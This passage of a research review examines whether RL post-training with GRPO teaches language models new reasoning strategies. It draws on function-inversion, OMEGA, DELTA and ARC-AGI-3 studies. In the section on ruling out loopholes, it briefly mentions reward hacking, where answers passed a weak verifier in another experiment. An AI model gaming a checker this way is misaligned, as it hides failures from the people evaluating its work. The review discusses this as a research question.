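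But a shortage of correct answers can't fully explain the finite-field result. If a model guesses at random among 11 numbers, 53% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one correct answer. GRPO then rewards whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. In the string task, a correct output is much better evidence that the model composed the functions properly. The finite-field model may therefore have received many rewards without learning anything useful from them.

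The earlier training may also have taught the two models different ways of solving problems. The finite-field solutions followed a rigid template, and the penalty during RL made it harder for the model to depart from that template. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a study of symbol-rewriting rules, reports that composed strategies emerged only if pretraining had included the single steps and also organized them into procedures that RL could shorten. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) likewise found that a model trained with RL on a symbol-rewriting task solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given many more attempts.

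Ma and Anand (2026) argue the opposite in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. In their program-writing task, SFT taught the model to compose, and RL maintained that ability without extending it to new depths. A handful of SFT examples was enough if they allowed no shortcut, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Differences in the quality of the SFT examples could therefore produce opposite results even with similar amounts of data.

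Krishnamurthy and colleagues used problems with three to five parts in both of their runs, so their result doesn't rule out that RL could have started with shorter compositions. Training the finite-field model with rewards on two-part problems would test this directly.

### Finding inputs for a given output

Composed functions have one correct output and an obvious method for finding it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) reversed the task to give the model a choice of methods. Given a function's code and an output, the model must find several strings of digits that produce that output.

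One of the functions replaces each digit with the size of its difference from the next digit, and compares the last digit with the first. Suppose the output is 321. If the first input digit is 0, the second must be 3. The third is then 1 or 5, and only 1 has the required difference of 1 from the first digit. So 031 is a solution, and adding 1 to every digit gives another, 142. Pang and Wang call this method derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and check each one. For this output, 14 of the 1,000 three-digit strings work.

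They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions that can turn several inputs into the same output. The outputs had four to six digits, and each problem asked for two solutions. If k is the number of solutions required and m the number submitted, the score for accuracy was

min(number of different correct solutions, k) / max(k, m)

A model that submits four strings when the problem asks for two can therefore score at most 0.5.

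On six new functions of the same kind, the trained model reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation in 85% of its answers. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder in four ways. When they asked for three to six solutions, accuracy stayed above 80%. The other three tests used longer outputs, longer outputs combined with requests for more solutions, and functions that changed the length of the string. In each of these three, the model used derivation in less than half of its answers, and its accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. In most failures, the model kept trying digits until it reached the token limit.

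Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified the methods and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 answers. But the researchers counted answers that got stuck in a loop as enumeration, and they acknowledge in their instructions to the classifier that such an answer may have begun with a valid derivation. Some of the apparent switch to enumeration may therefore consist of derivations that went wrong.

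### Neither a loophole nor a weak model?

Pang and Wang rule out reward hacking because the verifier checks what the task requires. It runs the function on every submitted string, removes duplicates and penalizes extra guesses. An answer that passes is therefore correct, unlike the lists of train names that passed the weak verifier in Helff and colleagues' experiment. The model also got its high score on the familiar problems mostly by valid derivation, so training had not rewarded a trick instead of the intended method.

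The researchers rule out an incapable base model as the explanation because the same model learned to solve about 90% of the familiar kind of problem. They chose this model because it could learn those problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on them after RL, so its failures on harder tests would have shown little about transfer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after just 20 training steps, which left little to study.

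The evidence against reward hacking is strong, but the evidence against inability is weaker for the length-changing functions. Pang and Wang deliberately chose new functions that shared building blocks with the training functions, so 90% accuracy on those doesn't show that the model could invert functions of a different kind. On the length-changing functions, the model used derivation in 48% of its answers, but only 6% of its answers were correct, so most of those derivations must have failed.

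### Adding one-to-one functions

As a remedy, Pang and Wang replaced half of the training problems with ones that use one-to-one functions. Each output of such a function has exactly one input, so the solver doesn't have to guess. For example, a function might reverse a string of digits and then add 1 to each, with 9 becoming 0. To invert it for the output 321, the solver subtracts 1 from each digit to get 210 and reverses the result to get 012.

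These problems look less like the tests than the original ones do, because they ask for only one solution. Yet training on them increased the use of derivation on the harder tests, which had length-changing functions, from 48% to 93% on average over three pairs of training runs. Average accuracy on those tests rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, while accuracy on the familiar kind of problem stayed about the same.

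More frequent derivation probably explains only part of the improvement. Even if every correct answer in the original runs came from a derivation, only about 11% of the derivations would have succeeded. At that rate, using derivation 93% of the time would give an accuracy of about 10%. The rest of the increase must come from a higher success rate among derivations or some other improvement.

The researchers tested two other explanations. Adding more functions of the original kind did not help, so greater variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. The one-to-one problems also weren't clearly harder, since the average reward in mixed training lagged at first but later caught up with that of the original training. The remedy also worked with a second set of functions.

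Pang and Wang's own explanation uses the amount of information needed to find a solution. If there are N possible inputs and S of them are correct, finding one takes log₂(N/S) bits. That is about 6 bits for the output 321 in the example with differences, and about 10 bits for a one-to-one function on three digits. Derivation excludes many candidates in one step, while each wrong guess excludes only one. They prove that, on average, GRPO credits each token according to how much it raises the probability of a correct final answer:

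Δp = p(success after the token) − p(success before the token)

Guessing earns less of this credit on one-to-one problems, so training on them favours derivation more strongly. The altered prompt in the introductory GRPO example also worked by making the shortcut fail. In two further experiments that fit this explanation, reducing the limit on answers from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and forbidding certain digits in the solution each increased derivation on the harder tests. But the proof is about the training problems, so it doesn't explain why a model that derives its answers on short outputs stops doing so on longer ones.

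Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer would use derivation or enumeration. For the original model, the classifier did better than the function and test set alone would allow, even before the model had written any reasoning. For the model with mixed training, it did so only after the model had analysed the function. The original model may therefore choose a method based on features of the prompt. These features could be superficial, or they could be legitimate signs of difficulty, such as the length of the output.

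When one-to-one problems made up three quarters of the training data, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with an even mix. It had less practice at finding several solutions, and it made more mistakes in its derivations. In one answer, it set up the right equations for a six-digit output, solved the first few, wrote that it would solve the others "similarly", and then gave two wrong strings.

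## Harder problems, new combinations and new methods

A problem can be new to a model in more than one way. When Pang and Wang lengthened the outputs of their functions, the model already had a method that would have worked but often didn't use it. Other problems require combining two methods, or using one the model has never practised. *OMEGA*, a June 2025 benchmark of computer-generated mathematics problems, tests these degrees of novelty separately. Its categories come from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

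### Three degrees of novelty

The smallest step beyond the training problems is a harder version of one of them. For example, the model might count the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon in training, then do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon in the test.

A new combination requires two skills that the model has practised only separately, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. In the test, the model must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

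The largest step from training to test is to a problem that needs a different method. In one training problem, the solver must count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The solver can add up the cases by number of c's (40 words have three, 60 have two and 30 have one) to get 130. In the test problem, the solver must count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with n, so it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

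These categories overlap. In the polynomial example, the first polynomial's only real root is 1, and the second's real roots are 2 and −2. A model that looked for shared real roots would wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor, so this combination also requires a small new idea.

### Training on the familiar side

For each split between familiar and unfamiliar problems, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 familiar problems and then tested it on both kinds. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed the same patterns. Zebra puzzles are logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, pets and so on. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent.

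| Novelty | Subject | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder case | Zebra puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Harder case | Geometry | +31 | +8 |
| New method | Matrix rank | +56 | −30 |

To test harder problems, the researchers trained the model on the two easiest levels and tested it on the third. On zebra puzzles, nearly all of a large gain carried over to the harder level, but in most subjects the gain was smaller there than on the levels used in training. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on the third level rose only from 6% to 10%. When the researchers trained the model on the first four levels, accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3%. However, the levels for this task depend on the size of the answer, so the failures may come more from arithmetic with longer numbers than from the structure of the problem.

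Reward training did not reliably improve performance on combinations of skills. It often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%, but most combinations improved by only a few points, and the combination of common divisors with polynomial roots did not improve at all. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced one skill in the pair with a related one, and often disappeared or became losses when they replaced both.

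Some of the low scores may reflect weak skills rather than a failure to combine them. For example, training raised accuracy on problems about matching patterns of letters from 6% to only 22%. A model that combined skills perfectly would still fail most problems that depended on matching these patterns.

In most settings that needed a new method, accuracy stayed near zero. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the familiar method, which worked on some of the simpler test problems. On matrix rank, accuracy on the new problems fell from 70% before training to 40% afterward. The researchers suggest that training reinforced a familiar approach at the expense of alternatives, which would resemble the losses on individual problems that Yang found.

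Guessing also works fairly often for matrix rank, because the answer is always a small whole number. The finished model DeepSeek-R1 seems to have relied on guesses when the matrices got larger. In its wrong answers, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning at the easiest level to less than 40% at the seventh, while speculation about the answer increased. The calculations it did write were more reliable at the higher levels, so arithmetic errors alone can't explain its failures.

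### When every attempt fails

In *OMEGA*, the model usually had some success on the training problems from the start. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model starts with none. Its benchmark, DELTA, consists of programming problems, some based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. A program can remove the square at the front and branch on its colour, or add a square at the end. The researchers invented a text notation for these programs, so no model could have learned it in pretraining.

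In one family of problems, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR). Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. One failed answer included a sensible plan to track how much of the sequence had appeared, but its program rejected the tape at the first wrong colour. It would have rejected BBRRR, which contains the sequence from the second square on. The program also lacked a keyword that the notation requires.

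Sun and colleagues first used a pass-or-fail reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. Every rollout failed, so none had an advantage and GRPO had nothing to learn from. A reward equal to the share of tests passed can still distinguish between failures. Suppose four programs pass 3, 3, 4 and 6 of 10 tests:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
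| Pass-or-fail reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Advantage | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0 | +1.63 |

Partial credit got the training started, but it stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. A program can earn a lot of partial credit without solving the problem. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test whose tape lacks the sequence.

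The researchers therefore used the partial reward only as a warm-up and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

Rare successes can explain why the second stage worked even though the same reward had failed earlier. Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 problems, for a total of 768. If the warm-up had raised the success rate only to 0.1%, about 54% of the steps would have contained at least one correct program. A correct program in a group of failures gets a large advantage, so even occasional successes can eventually change the model.

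Sun and colleagues conclude that reward training can teach a model strategies that it could not execute before. The result is strong evidence against the view that such training only makes existing solutions more frequent. But zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't prove that the model could never have succeeded, since a rare success had many more chances to occur in the roughly 346,000 rollouts of the 450 training steps. The failed answer also already contained the general idea of tracking progress through a sequence. Training may have taught the model to carry out that idea correctly in an unfamiliar notation. The test problems came from the same family as the training problems, so the perfect score doesn't show that the skill transfers to other kinds of problems.

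Practice on related problems could replace the warm-up. The researchers trained the model on three simple families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice at matching more general colour patterns led to near-complete success at finding sequences, but practice at comparing numbers written with the colours as binary digits did not. The intermediate problems had to share some structure with the target, not just be of similar difficulty.

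The staged reward also failed on a harder family of problems, in which the program has to put a sequence such as BR at the beginning of the tape. Programs can add squares only at the end, so one solution is to add a yellow marker and then BR, move the original squares one by one from the front to the end, and remove the marker. Partial credit rose slightly here, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. As with the single AIME problem in Clay and colleagues' study, partial credit can help a model that rarely or never succeeds, but it doesn't give the model the idea it needs to solve the problem.

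### Bouncing balls

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues had the model write programs that predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The six training families each had 1,000 easy problems and added one complication, such as a rotating container, a moving container, gravity or a second ball. The model solved some of these problems before training, so the researchers used the pass-or-fail reward throughout. Accuracy on the training problems jumped to about 70% after roughly 200 steps.

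| Test problems | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| Unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion | near zero |

The model had solved almost none of the combinations before training. If it makes independent errors on two complications that it handles 70% to 85% of the time, it should solve about 49% to 72% of the problems that combine them. Its scores fit this estimate, so combining the complications seems to have added little difficulty beyond that of each one alone.

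Sun and colleagues attribute the contrast with *OMEGA* to how the parts fit together. A programmer can often add gravity to a simulation of a moving container by merging two pieces of code, while a mathematical combination may need a new line of reasoning. This explanation is plausible, and success in the string-function experiments also depended on more than knowing the separate skills. But the two studies also used different base models and amounts of training data, so the type of task may not be the only cause.

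The new kinds of motion included starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. According to the researchers, such cases require the model to discover new regularities. But an accurate general simulator could predict the ball's position without recognizing that the path repeats. The near-zero scores may therefore come partly from programs that mishandle unusual collisions or let small errors build up, not only from the lack of a new method.

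### More varied solutions before the rewards

The solutions a model imitates before reward training also affect how well it does on new combinations. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-1.7B on solutions to computer-generated puzzles. Each copy was trained on the same number of solutions, but the number of other language models that wrote them (the teachers) varied from one to five. All copies then received the same reward training on *OMEGA*'s training problems.

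The copy with five teachers solved 46.4% of 265 combination problems from *OMEGA* within 64 attempts (pass@64), compared with 37.4% for the copy with one teacher. Both had learned from 16 types of puzzle. For copies that had learned from 399 types, the scores were 47.2% and 34.0%. With a single attempt, copies with more than one teacher had smaller advantages, averaging 4.9 and 3.2 points. Copies with several teachers also did better than those with one when the reward training used other reasoning tasks, so no training stage included *OMEGA* problems.

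Adding teachers did not always improve results. Scores were highest with two teachers when there were 16 types of puzzle, and with four when there were 399. Adding a teacher also changes where the solutions come from, so part of the benefit may come from particular teachers suiting the student better.

To test variety more directly, Zhang and colleagues used a program to represent each correct solution in a pool from *OMEGA* as a sequence of steps, such as substituting, factoring or splitting into cases. They then selected 50,000 solutions with very different sequences and 50,000 with similar ones. After the same reward training, OLMo 3 7B reached a pass@64 of 45.4% with the varied set and 39.4% with the similar set. But this reward training included other problems from the same out-of-distribution pool as the test problems. The model had therefore practised these kinds of problem, so the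 result is weaker evidence about structures it had never seen.

Zhang and colleagues think that varied solutions help because they give GRPO more groups with both successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is mixed with probability

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Two models with the same average accuracy of 50% can produce very different shares of mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. With eight rollouts per problem, over 99% of groups are mixed if a model solves every problem half the time, but none are if it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. In a separate experiment on ordinary mathematics problems, a model fine-tuned on varied solutions produced mixed groups on 54.7% of prompts before reward training, compared with 46.9% for one fine-tuned on similar solutions. The model fine-tuned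 on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy.

That comparison used only 64 prompts, so the difference amounts to five prompts. Each condition in these experiments also had just one training run. A real benefit is likely because the results consistently go in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. The explanation fits the finite-field experiment, in which reward training improved only the solution methods that the model had already learned by imitation.

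### Games without instructions

The models in these training experiments had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, so their failures don't show the limits of language models in general. ARC-AGI-3 tests much larger systems on turn-based puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, and humans can solve all of the games.

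The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported in March 2026 that the leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on the games' rules, the positions of objects and its plans. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored up to 99.9%. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence that a language model can work out unfamiliar rules from experience. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real-world situations.

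Progress in mathematics also shows that a model can score low on one kind of unfamiliar problem and still have exceptional ability on another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. Yet the technology news site The Decoder reported that the same model scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup.

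The test setup accounts for part of these differences. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI tripled the score by keeping the reasoning and summarizing older material when the record became too long. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on the effort level, and at least 96.7% at every effort level on the adapted setup.

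These are again finished models, and OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it trained them to show how much of the remaining progress came from reward training. It is also unclear how closely their training tasks resembled the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but also regrets how little outsiders know about how it works. He considers the key question to be how robust its new ability is.

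A more openly documented system also did well without training on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open Qwen model that test hypotheses about a game's rules with short series of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files. The best version scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which is separate from ARC Prize's tests of commercial models. One of the submissions selected for the competition used weights from reward training, but Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices in design, inference and training.
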